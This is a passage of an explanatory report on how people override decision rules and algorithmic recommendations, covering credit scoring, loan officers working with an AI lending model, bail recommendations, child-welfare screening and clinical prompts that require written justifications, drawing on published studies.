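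A credit score is the sum of points for facts such as an applicant's payment history, current debts and time with their present employer. Applicants with higher scores are usually safer borrowers. The bank lends to applicants who score at or above a cut-off and refuses the rest. Managers choose the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the cost of extra defaults.

Suppose 60 borrowers at the cut-off repay for every one who defaults. By the earlier formula, the bank breaks even on them if a default costs 60 times the profit on a good loan. If a recession cuts the odds to 30 to one, the bank loses money on people just above the cut-off, and an officer who refuses them improves on the rule. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the US regulator of national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, uses the same odds to show how a score can still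 rank applicants correctly while the risk at every score rises.

### How banks count overrides

The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), written for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another American bank supervisor, uses the same two override rates as the OCC, one for low-side (permissive) overrides and one for high-side (protective) overrides:

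low-side rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

high-side rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off. For example, staff might use their own judgment for everyone who scores from 190 to 210, and the bank might leave those decisions out of its override figures. The OCC objects to this practice and tells banks to measure overrides from the top of the band. Otherwise a bank could lower its override rate just by widening the band.

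The supervisors also sort overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule managers have set for certain applications. An informational override relies on a fact missing from the score, such as large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override is based on what the OCC calls "gut feeling".

Many informational overrides depend on soft information, which is what an officer knows about a borrower that does not fit into a standard form. An officer might know that a shopkeeper's son has promised to help with the payments, or that a firm's debts rose because of a building renovation that is now finished. Hard information, such as income or the number of missed payments, is easy to include in the score.

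Neither the OCC nor the FDIC specifies how high an override rate must be to cause concern. The OCC tells each bank to set its own maximum, because a reasonable rate depends on the product and on how the bank uses the score. BankersOnline, a trade website, repeats a rumour that examiners look for possible discrimination when overrides exceed 10 percent, but adds that the figure does not appear in the examination procedures. The FDIC warns that a bank with a high volume of overrides might as well have no cut-off score. It also tells examiners to follow up when a bank makes almost no exceptions to its lending policy, since the policy may be too vague for any loan to violate.

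### Discretion at German savings banks

In *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions*, Steffen, Puri and Rocholl (2012) examined more than a million loan applications from customers of German savings banks. They found that officers' discretion was widespread and economically significant, especially for customers of medium credit quality who already had a relationship with their bank.

Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed any differently from other loans. If the banks had refused those loans, they would have lost business, apparently without making the rest of their lending safer. But this is weak evidence that officers can tell good borrowers from bad ones. The discretionary loans might have performed just as well if officers had chosen them at random, and nobody can observe how the applicants whom officers refused would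 have repaid.

The officers relied on soft information mainly for customers with no credit history, such as young people. For customers with a history, they relied mainly on hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line. A bank could add this kind of hard information to the score and get the same benefit without an override.

### An experiment with a slider

Researchers can measure what discretion adds only if some lenders have more of it than others for reasons unrelated to their skill or their customers. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, arranged this with 428 companies that offer trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. Each unpaid bill is in effect a short loan, usually without interest, and the company has to decide how much each customer may owe.

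The companies got advice from a credit-scoring platform called Credit2B. Its model, a neural network trained on millions of past transactions, scored each customer from 0 to 100 on the chance of paying on time. It also recommended a credit line, the most the customer should owe. The average company had more than 7,000 customers, so its staff could hardly study each one. Many companies limited how far staff could depart from the recommendation, and staff often had to attach the platform's report to get a loan approved.

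At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a new on-screen control, a line with a marker set at the recommended amount. They were instructed to drag the marker towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive" if they had private information about the customer. Moving the marker changed the credit report, so these lenders could depart from the model and still hand in the paperwork their employer required. The other lenders saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

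Costello and colleagues compared what each customer owed with the credit line the model recommended, because the platform did not save the slider's movements. If the model recommended $10,000 and the customer owed $13,000, the deviation was 30 percent. This method assumes that customers borrow as much as they are allowed, which is plausible for free credit but not always true. The average deviation was 62 percent from October 2018 to February 2019, which includes the two months before the slider was introduced, so many of these lenders did not follow the model closely.

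Over the next three months, deviations increased by 18 percent more among lenders with the slider than among the rest. Total lending did not change detectably. The lenders with the slider made many small cuts (protective overrides) and fewer, larger increases (permissive overrides). They also moved credit from customers with the highest scores towards customers with lower ones.

Overall, the results favoured discretion. Customers of the lenders with the slider improved more, both in how promptly they paid and in their later credit scores. The effect on credit risk varied by type of customer:

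| Customers | Credit risk with the slider, compared with no slider |
|---|---|
| Companies with public financial statements | No detectable difference |
| Private companies with social media accounts | No detectable difference |
| Private companies with neither | Better |
| Customers for whom several lenders competed | Worse, but future sales orders grew more |

Costello and colleagues conclude that human judgment helps when the model has little public information about a borrower. That advantage seems to disappear when the company has a social media account. The result for contested customers is harder to call a mistake, because generous credit may win a supplier orders worth more than the added risk, and the model was built to predict late payment, not sales. An override can make the predicted outcome worse and still serve the institution, as it can when judges have aims besides prediction.

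Some direct evidence suggests that staff used soft information. When lenders deviated a lot from the recommendation for a customer, they were more likely to have written a comment about that customer in the previous year. One comment recorded a customer's promise that "we will eventually pay you guys" because the supplier had allowed 45 days from the start. That remark would be hard to use in a model, and it is debatable whether it should raise or lower a credit line.

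Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that soft information explains the results. Deviations grew most for newer customers, whereas soft information should have made them grow most for long-standing customers, whom staff had had time to get to know. Deviations also seemed larger for public companies than for private ones, although the sample of public companies was small. Sutherland considers salience as an alternative explanation, in which a new control in the middle of the screen may have prompted staff to think harder about credit lines, whether or not they knew anything special. Nearly all the lenders with the slider changed their behaviour in the first month, which fits salience at least as well as it fits staff suddenly using private knowledge.

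The experiment also compares more discretion with less, so it cannot show how the model would have done with no human involvement. It lasted three months, and a bad credit decision can take longer than that to go wrong. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board, but random assignment limits how much this could have affected the result.

### Loan officers against an AI's recommendations

At a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses, loan officers made the lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to decide with the AI's advice, partly to reach customers for whom soft information might matter more and partly in response to a government cap on interest rates.

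The AI, which uses about 20,000 variables, recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. Officers may change any of these. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers gave borrowers more favourable terms than the AI recommended, lending 27 percent more, charging 14.5 percent interest instead of 18.2 percent, and allowing 25 months for repayment instead of 17.

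To value these changes, Chen and colleagues compare each loan's actual profit with the profit it would have made on the AI's terms. Actual profit is the present value of all repayments, including any money recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. To calculate the profit on the AI's terms, they scale the loan to the recommended size and apply the recommended interest rate. They then divide the difference between the two profits by the size of the actual loan.

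Suppose the AI recommends lending 120,000 yuan for a year at 18 percent, but the officer lends 160,000 yuan at 14.5 percent. If the borrower repays in full, the company earns 23,200 yuan in interest instead of 21,600. Ignoring the adjustment for the timing of payments, the officer's decision gains 1,600 yuan, or 1 percent of the officer's loan. But if the borrower defaults and the company loses half of what it lent, it loses 80,000 yuan instead of 60,000, so the officer's decision costs 20,000 yuan, or 12.5 percent of the loan.

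By this measure, officers added a little value. The average loan made 13,153 yuan, compared with 12,109 on the AI's terms. The difference averaged 0.21 percent of the amount lent but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. Officers did better than the AI on 57 percent of loans.

The measure depends on what would have happened under terms that nobody offered. Chen and colleagues assume that those terms would not have changed whether the borrower defaulted. But a smaller loan might have been easier to repay, in which case the measure is biased in the officers' favor. A higher interest rate might have driven good borrowers away or pushed struggling ones into default, in which case it is biased in the AI's favor.

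The assumption matters most for low-side overrides, the loans that the AI would have rejected. For these, the researchers assume that the company would have lent the money anyway, at the previous month's average interest rate and with the same default risk. If a rejected applicant gets a loan from an officer and then defaults, that loan is therefore compared with an imaginary one that carries the same risk. The study can show whether officers' terms earned more than the AI's, but it provides little evidence on whether officers were right to accept applicants the AI rejected. It has no data on high-side overrides because it covers only approved loans.

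Comparisons between officers' decisions are more informative than the average. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was in each circumstance, in percentage points of the loan amount.

| Circumstance | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer's comments were among the longest quarter | +0.37 |
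| Officer approved the loan at the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Officer asked for data that the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer lagged behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower shared a home town | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Soft information helped, but the harmful circumstances mostly had larger effects. An officer who shares a home town with the borrower should have more soft information about them, but also has a reason to do them a favour, and the favouritism seems to have had the stronger effect. Officers who lagged could see their colleagues' progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Pressure to approve more loans is a known danger. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards*, found that paying officers by volume raised the likelihood of default by 28 percent.

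The evidence for the benefits of soft information is also weaker than the evidence for the harms. When Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the AI's limit, if it allowed that much, the estimated benefits shrank and most could have been due to chance. The losses from home-town ties and lagging behind colleagues remained clear. The results for long comments also don't show that writing helped, because an officer who has learned more about a borrower has more to write.

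In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on their default rates as well as on the number of loans they approved. The loss associated with a shared home town fell from 1.57 to 0.31 percentage points, and notes about family support became more valuable. But the loss associated with lagging behind colleagues grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points, and officers' performance at busy hours worsened. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the pattern suggests that the value of an officer's discretion depends heavily on what the employer rewards.

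ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information-systems researcher, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Officers can question recommendations and still accept most of them, so the finding supports scrutiny more than frequent overrides.

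### Taking the decision away from officers

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, ran a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come mainly from riskier or more complicated loans, where an officer's knowledge is supposed to matter most. However, the experiment did not test officers who could see a score and override it.

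Forbidding overrides does not remove discretion if officers still enter the data. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications at a large European bank whose officers could not override a rejection but could change the applicant's details and request a new score. The officers earned bonuses for the volume of loans, not for repayment, and scored each application 1.83 times on average. In one case, the system rejected an application with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a pass, then corrected the debts to €19,000, which produced another rejection, and then put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. Some repeat attempts must have been honest corrections, but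 the number of attempts jumped just below the cut-off, and when the bank moved the cut-off in January 2009, the jump moved with it. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts went with a 10 to 15 percent higher default rate. Cohen and colleagues feared that probation officers who lost the power to override would also alter the data.

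## Why do overrides run towards caution in some jobs and towards permission in others?

Federal probation officers almost never lower anyone's risk level, while clinicians override most medication warnings. The leading explanation is that people lean towards whichever error harms them less, even if it harms other people more.

Decision-makers can face bad press, a lost election or a reprimand when others see them make a mistake. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that in bail and lending a mistake shows only after a lenient choice, when a released defendant misses court or a borrower stops paying. A judge who worries about blame will therefore jail too many people. A recommendation can change this, because a judge who follows it, rather than overriding it, can share the blame for a mistake with whoever wrote it.

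By the same reasoning, overrides should run towards permission where the decision-maker gains from being lenient. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each loan loses money by refusing a good borrower, while the bank bears most of the loss from lending to a bad one.

Albright puts the bail version into a formula. A judge sets money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct,

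where both costs are costs to the judge. Suppose half of the defendants who get money bail can't pay and stay in jail. Suppose also that a detention costs the judge 1 unit, and misconduct by someone she released without money bail costs her 10. She sets money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5 percent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for misconduct, her threshold rises to 10 percent. She now releases everyone in between, although her view of how risky they are has not changed.

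### Blame in bail decisions

Some court staff openly describe wanting to avoid blame. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, most of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers score defendants with a tool and may override its recommendation to the judge. One officer said he opposed release for anyone charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, so that a later crime "can't come back on pretrial". Another agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and not the staff's opinion. Officers had other motives too. One opposed releasing homeless heroin users because she thought they would die outside. The interviews show that officers think about blame, but they don't measure how many overrides it causes.

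A 2011 law in Kentucky makes it possible to measure the effect of a recommendation. From March 2011, pretrial officers there scored defendants from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, the new law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. Judges could already learn the risk level, so if recommendations matter only because they carry information, the law should have had little effect on judges' decisions.

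Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions made before and after the law took effect. Before the law, 90 percent of defendants were low or moderate risk, but judges released only about a third of them without money bail. The law raised that share by 15 percentage points, an increase of about half, while decisions for high-risk defendants barely changed.

Part of the rise could have come from judges who had not asked for the risk level before the law made them consider it, so Albright looked at defendants close to the cut-offs. Before the law, defendants who scored 13 were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those who scored 14. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points, an increase of 6.2. At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides, the gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after.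 The ratio of those two gaps suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent leaves 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation. Only 16 percent of defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases.

Albright concludes that the recommendation shielded judges from blame, but she did not measure blame. Judges may instead have followed the recommendation because the law showed them what the legislature wanted, or because departing from it meant giving the pretrial officer a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. One of her checks makes these alternatives more plausible. Release without money bail rose by about 15 points among people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, as much as in the whole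 sample. These defendants are unlikely to cause a scandal, so a shield from blame should have mattered less for them. Albright is more cautious in another abstract of the paper, where she says only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

Elections test the blame explanation more directly, because they change public scrutiny while the recommendation stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after it. Judges therefore made fewer permissive overrides when a visible mistake could cost them their job. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra caution seems to have done little to improve safety.

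### Pay for making more loans

In 2005, a large American bank changed how it paid about half of its small-business loan officers in New England. Instead of a fixed salary, they now got 80 percent of that salary plus a bonus based half on how much they lent, a quarter on how many loans they made and a quarter on how fast they decided. Officers lost the bonus if reviewers found more than 5 percent of their approvals unsatisfactory. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compared these officers with colleagues who stayed on salary. The bank had chosen who got the new pay according to which of two computer systems held their personnel records, and the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions the year before.

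The bank hoped the bonus would bring in new customers. Applications did not increase, but officers made 31 percent more loans, and the average loan was 15 percent larger. In 17 percent of cases they approved more than the customer had asked for, compared with 3.5 percent among officers on salary. Defaults within a year rose by 24 percent. The bank's risk managers, who checked the results every month, noticed the defaults, and the bank ended the scheme in early 2006.

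The borrowers the officers approved had credit scores similar to those of other officers' borrowers. Credit scores counted for nearly twice as much in the decision as before, while the officers' own risk ratings, which reflected interviews and other soft information, counted for about two-thirds less. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that officers ignored bad news that was not in the file. In effect, the officers became more permissive by making fewer protective overrides: they stopped refusing people whom the hard information favoured. A count of overrides alone could have suggested that they had become more disciplined.

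The 2013 draft by Agarwal and Ben-David, which reported the 28 percent rise in defaults given earlier, concluded the opposite, that officers on volume pay used more discretion. The journal version, Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), keeps the later conclusion and the 24 percent figure.

How loan officers are paid can also change how risky a loan looks to them. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) recruited loan officers from Indian banks to judge real past applications whose outcomes the researchers knew. Their main analysis covers 206 officers and 14,369 decisions. The researchers randomly assigned each officer a pay scheme for each session. Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for refusing a loan. Another scheme added a penalty for defaults,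 and a third paid for every approval, whether or not the borrower repaid.

Compared with the basic scheme, paying officers for every approval reduced profit per loan by up to 5 percent of the median loan size, while the penalty for defaults raised it by up to 3.5 percent. Officers also rated each applicant's credit quality from 0 to 100. The ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers told them that nobody running the experiment would review the ratings. Yet officers paid for every approval gave ratings up to 0.3 standard deviations more favourable, for both good and bad loans.

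In their 2012 draft, Cole and colleagues attribute this to wishful thinking, because officers don't like to believe that the loans they want to approve are bad. Whatever the cause, incentives can change a person's estimate of risk as well as how much risk they will accept. A bank that relied on its officers' ratings might therefore think it had a safer set of loans when it had a worse one. The experiment used short sessions and small sums, so the effect may be larger or smaller on the job. Officers on volume pay still rejected some loans, which Cole and colleagues attribute partly to the officers' concern for their careers and reputations.

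### Why do child-welfare screeners override high scores?

In Allegheny County, staff overrode 18 percent of the tool's defaults to investigate and 19 percent of its defaults not to. If fear of blame were the main influence, overrides towards investigation should have been far more common, because the public may blame a screener who dismisses a call against the tool's advice if the child then dies.

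How often the tool warns only partly explains why most overrides were permissive. Override rates were nearly equal for the two defaults, but the default to investigate applied to almost three times as many children as the default not to, so 73 percent of the overrides were permissive. Blame should still have made people more likely to override the default not to investigate, and the nearly equal rates show no sign of that.

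Workload might offset the fear of blame. A needless investigation takes up a caseworker's time, whereas a needless detention mostly harms the defendant, and screeners do consider how many staff are available. Comparing overrides on busy and quiet days would test this. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, found that soft information led to worse loans when loan officers were busy. This shows that busy people judge less well, but not that they become more lenient.

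Distrust of the score could explain why the two rates are so similar, since people who ignore a tool depart from it in both directions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with judges and court officials, in which judges called a risk tool "useless" and routinely ignored it. But Allegheny's staff did not ignore their tool, because their decisions moved towards both defaults after it was introduced, although other changes in county policy may explain some of this.

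Which option is the default probably explains more. Departing from the default takes effort and may need a supervisor's agreement, while following it gives staff a defence if a case goes wrong. This would explain why staff investigated fewer low-scoring children once the default was not to investigate them, and why Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the law recommended leniency. It does not explain why staff still chose not to investigate nearly one in five of the children for whom investigation was the default. They may feel that the law protects them when an allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse. But it is easy to find an incentive that fits a pattern after seeing it, so experiments that change the incentives are better evidence than comparisons between jobs.

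The direction of overrides also depends on the rule's cut-off. The judge described earlier, who detains anyone whose risk is above 10 percent, makes only protective overrides when the cut-off is 20 percent. If it were 5 percent, the same judge would make only permissive ones. A low cut-off may be why the mid-Atlantic judges overrode more than half of detention recommendations, which fear of blame does not easily explain. It also helps explain the medication figures, since many alerts warn about very small risks, although alert fatigue may add to those overrides. The blame explanation fits probation better than it fits the other two cases, although the official policy on sex offences accounts for part of the federal officers' lean towards caution.

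### When the decision-maker gains from going ahead

The evidence is stronger on how incentives move decisions than on why each profession leans the way it does. Incentives should push people towards permission when they profit from going ahead and others bear most of the harm. Suppose going ahead brings the decision-maker a gain of 5 units and might cause 100 units of harm. If everyone's losses count, going ahead is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 5 percent. If the decision-maker bears only a fifth of the harm, they benefit on average from going ahead whenever the chance is below 25 percent. If wishful thinking also makes them see half the true risk, they will go ahead until the true chance reaches 50 percent.

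The lending studies suggest that such a person may make few formal overrides. They may instead rate the risk as lower, or follow a rule that permits them to proceed when they have private reasons to stop. Delay probably weakens the effect of both penalties and rewards. When Cole and colleagues postponed payment by three months, penalties for bad loans did less to make officers careful, and paying them by loan volume did less damage.

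The drift should be weaker where harm appears quickly and is easy to trace to the person who decided, and it could reverse if one visible failure would hurt that person more than many successes would help. It should also be weaker where someone who does not share in the gain watches the results and can stop the activity. The American bank's risk managers stopped it within about a year, which was possible because many of the bad loans defaulted within months. A monitor would have much less evidence to act on where harm takes years to appear or falls on people who cannot tell what caused it.

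## Does having to write a reason change what people decide?

Requiring a written reason makes overriding a rule a little more work, because only people who depart from the rule have to write one. Institutions usually hope the requirement will improve decisions, but it could reduce the number of overrides without making the remaining ones any better.

### Deterrence, selection and better thinking

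Having to write a reason could discourage people from overriding at all (deterrence). It could lead them to drop bad overrides and keep good ones (selection). It could also make them think harder about each case, so that they notice good overrides they would otherwise have missed.

Suppose staff make 100 overrides a month, of which 40 improve on the rule and 60 do not. The table shows how each effect might change these numbers.

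| Effect of the requirement | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Deterrence only | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Selection | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Better thinking | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Deterrence and selection both halve the override rate here, so we can't tell which occurred from the rate alone. Deterrence alone may still be worthwhile, because it stops 30 bad overrides and only 20 good ones. It does more harm than good if losing a good override is more than one and a half times as bad as making a bad one.

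To show deterrence, researchers only need to find that overrides fall by more than in a control group. To show selection, someone has to judge which overrides were good, as hospital reviewers do for medication alerts, and find that the bad ones fell by a larger proportion than the good ones. Better thinking is the hardest to show, and it takes cases with known answers, like the old loan files that Cole and colleagues gave to Indian loan officers. People who must give reasons would have to get more of these cases right than people who don't, including some where the rule is wrong and those who give no reasons follow it.

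Requiring a written reason could discourage unjustified overrides more than justified ones, because a reason is harder to write when there isn't a good one. A doctor with a positive throat swab can say so in a few words, while one who is giving in to an insistent patient has to admit it or make something up. That advantage disappears if the institution accepts whatever people write.

Deterring overrides also favours whatever the rule recommends. If the rule is to go ahead and staff must write a reason only when they don't, the requirement discourages caution.

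### The antibiotic trial

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds, even though viruses cause most of these illnesses and antibiotics do not work against viruses. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to reduce this prescribing. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three of the interventions for 18 months. All the clinicians first received education about the prescribing guidelines.

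The decision rule here is the guideline against prescribing antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and similar infections, so prescribing them is a permissive override. The override rate is the share of visits for these illnesses at which the clinician prescribed an antibiotic. The researchers left out patients with other conditions or infections that might justify an antibiotic.

In one intervention, called accountable justification, clinicians ordering an antibiotic were prompted to type a reason, which went into the patient's record. According to the research team's pilot study, the prompt summarised the guideline and included a notice that colleagues would be able to see the text. If the clinician left the box empty, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" appeared in the record. Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

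The second intervention, suggested alternatives, showed clinicians a list of other treatments. The third, peer comparison, regularly emailed them about whether they were among the "top performers" with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing.

| Practices | Rate at start | Rate at month 18 | Extra fall compared with controls (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
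| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (−0.1 to 7.8) |

The rate in the justification practices fell by 18 points, from 23.2 to 5.2 percent, but the controls' rate also fell by 11 points. If the justification practices had improved only as much as the controls, they would have ended at 12.2 percent, which is 7.0 points above their actual rate. Meeker and colleagues' estimate also adjusts for earlier trends and for the other interventions, since a practice could have more than one.

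About three-fifths of the fall would therefore probably have happened without the prompt. Turner (2016), in *Behavioral Interventions Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections*, attributes the controls' improvement to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. But the controls' rate kept falling in the year after the interventions ended, so a long-term decline in prescribing probably explains part of the improvement.

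Although Turner also concludes that suggesting alternatives did not work, its estimated effect was almost as large as that of peer comparison, but less certain. Like the justification prompt, the list of alternatives interrupted clinicians at the computer, but it did not ask them to explain anything. The trial gives good evidence that the justification prompt reduced prescribing, but only weak evidence that writing a reason did more than an interruption would have.

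The result shows deterrence, as the researchers intended. According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, education may do little for clinicians who already know the guidelines, and the new interventions might deter them more effectively. The trial does not show that clinicians dropped bad overrides while keeping good ones, because its main measure counts every antibiotic prescribed at these visits as a mistake. If nearly all of them were mistakes, this hardly matters for the trial, since there were few good overrides to lose, but the result is then a poor guide to settings where a third or half of overrides are right.

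### A pilot in which the prompt made no difference

Persell, Doctor and colleagues had first tried the same three interventions on 28 clinicians at one Chicago practice (*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, 2016). Over a year, the clinicians' rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent, but those with the justification prompt did no better than the rest. Their rate fell by 17.5 points, compared with 23.5 for the others. The rate fell by 8.0 points among the three clinicians who had only the prompt, and by 8.6 among the four who had no intervention.

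Adjusted for earlier prescribing, the odds of an inappropriate prescription were 0.98 times as high with the prompt as without it. The plausible range runs from 0.42 to 2.29, so the pilot was too small to rule out a large benefit. Prescribing was also already so low in every group that there was little left to reduce.

The justification prompt looked less effective when the researchers counted all visits for respiratory illness, including those where an antibiotic may be right, which gave them more than three times as many visits. Peer comparison and suggested alternatives each cut the odds of a prescription by about a quarter, while the prompt had no detectable effect.

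Something other than the prompt must have caused most of the fall. The rate among ten doctors at the same practice who did not take part fell only from 35.3 to 28.6 percent. The participants had completed a course on the guidelines, received up to $300 a month and knew that researchers were examining their prescriptions. Persell and colleagues think that being observed may explain much of the change, although doctors who volunteer for such a study may also be more ready to change. If they are right, requiring a written reason may affect decisions more because someone will read it than because the doctor has to write it.

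Clinicians could have avoided the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, much as the European loan officers changed applicants' details to get a better score. The pilot found no sign of this, since the share of respiratory visits with a diagnosis that does not call for antibiotics rose slightly, from 26.0 to 28.7 percent.

To check whether patients had gone without antibiotics they needed, the researchers also looked for patients who left without an antibiotic and returned within 30 days with a bacterial respiratory infection. They found 18 such return visits, or 0.74 percent. A doctor who did not know which interventions each clinician had received judged that an antibiotic might have helped in eight of these cases, or 0.31 percent. None of the eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups.

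By the earlier formula, a 0.31 percent chance of helping would justify an antibiotic only if missing a useful prescription were more than about 320 times as bad as giving a needless one. The true chance may be higher, because the check missed anyone who would have benefited but did not come back. Eight cases are too few to compare the groups, so their even spread is weak evidence that the prompt was safe.

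### What happened when the prompts stopped

*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed the practices in the main trial for 12 months after the interventions ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the prescribing rates, which differ slightly from the trial's final figures because they come from a separate analysis.

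| Practices | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |

The justification practices' lead over the controls shrank from 8.1 to 1.6 points, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The peer comparison practices' lead shrank from 9.4 to 5.5 points. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts disappeared, whereas peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image.

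This is evidence against the idea that writing reasons teaches people lasting good judgment. The prompt may still have improved people's thinking while it was there, because a prompt that works by making someone stop and think about a case would stop working once it was removed.

### A later trial with older patients

In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of prompt as part of a larger package. They randomly assigned 60 Chicago-area practices, with 371 clinicians, to a short online course alone or to the course plus on-screen alerts for 18 months from September 2020.

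One alert appeared when a clinician ordered a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man of 76 or older with no history of the disease. Another concerned urine tests without a specific reason in women of 65 or older. Both warned of the harms of needless testing and prompted the clinician for a reason, which then appeared in the record under the heading "Testing Justification". The PSA alert also said that most of the clinician's colleagues rarely or never ordered the test for such patients. A third alert, on overtreating diabetes in patients of 75 or older, did not prompt for a reason.

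Compared with the controls, practices with the alerts had 8.7 fewer PSA tests and 5.5 fewer unexplained urine tests per 100 eligible patients a year. Diabetes overtreatment fell by only 1.4 per 100. The two testing alerts, which asked for a reason, had the larger effects, but clinicians may find it easier to skip a test than to change a drug a patient already takes. The alerts also combined the request for a reason with warnings and social pressure, so nobody can tell how much the request contributed.

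Another weakness of the urine result is that the researchers counted a test as unexplained if the record contained no diagnosis that called for it. A clinician who responded to the alert by recording a symptom, and then ordered the test anyway, would seem to have improved without changing the decision. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate needless testing from poor record-keeping.

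The alerts did not lead to more emergency care for urinary infections. But very high blood sugar became slightly more common among patients whose diabetes had been overtreated, by about 0.5 per 100. The diabetes alert did not ask for a reason, but the result suggests that pressure to treat less can lead to too little treatment.

HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that in the year after the alerts ended, PSA testing rose again in the practices that had received them, and the small difference in diabetes overtreatment disappeared. Only the difference in urine testing lasted. Clinicians may have kept the habit of ordering fewer tests, or of recording a symptom. Persell said in Northwestern University's *Reducing Unnecessary Care With Electronic Alerts* that the effect on PSA testing "dissipates quickly over time".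 He and his colleagues recommend leaving such alerts in place, or showing them less often to limit alert fatigue.

Overlapping teams ran the pilot and both larger trials. The systematic review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* notes that one American research group conducted both the pilot and the main antibiotic trial. A trial by an unconnected team would therefore be especially valuable.

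### Making overrides harder also blocks good ones

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, attribute the modest results of earlier drug-interaction alerts to clinicians' low response to them. One remedy is to make alerts harder to dismiss, and Strom's team tested an extreme version of this at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. The trial began in August 2006 and involved 1,981 clinicians.

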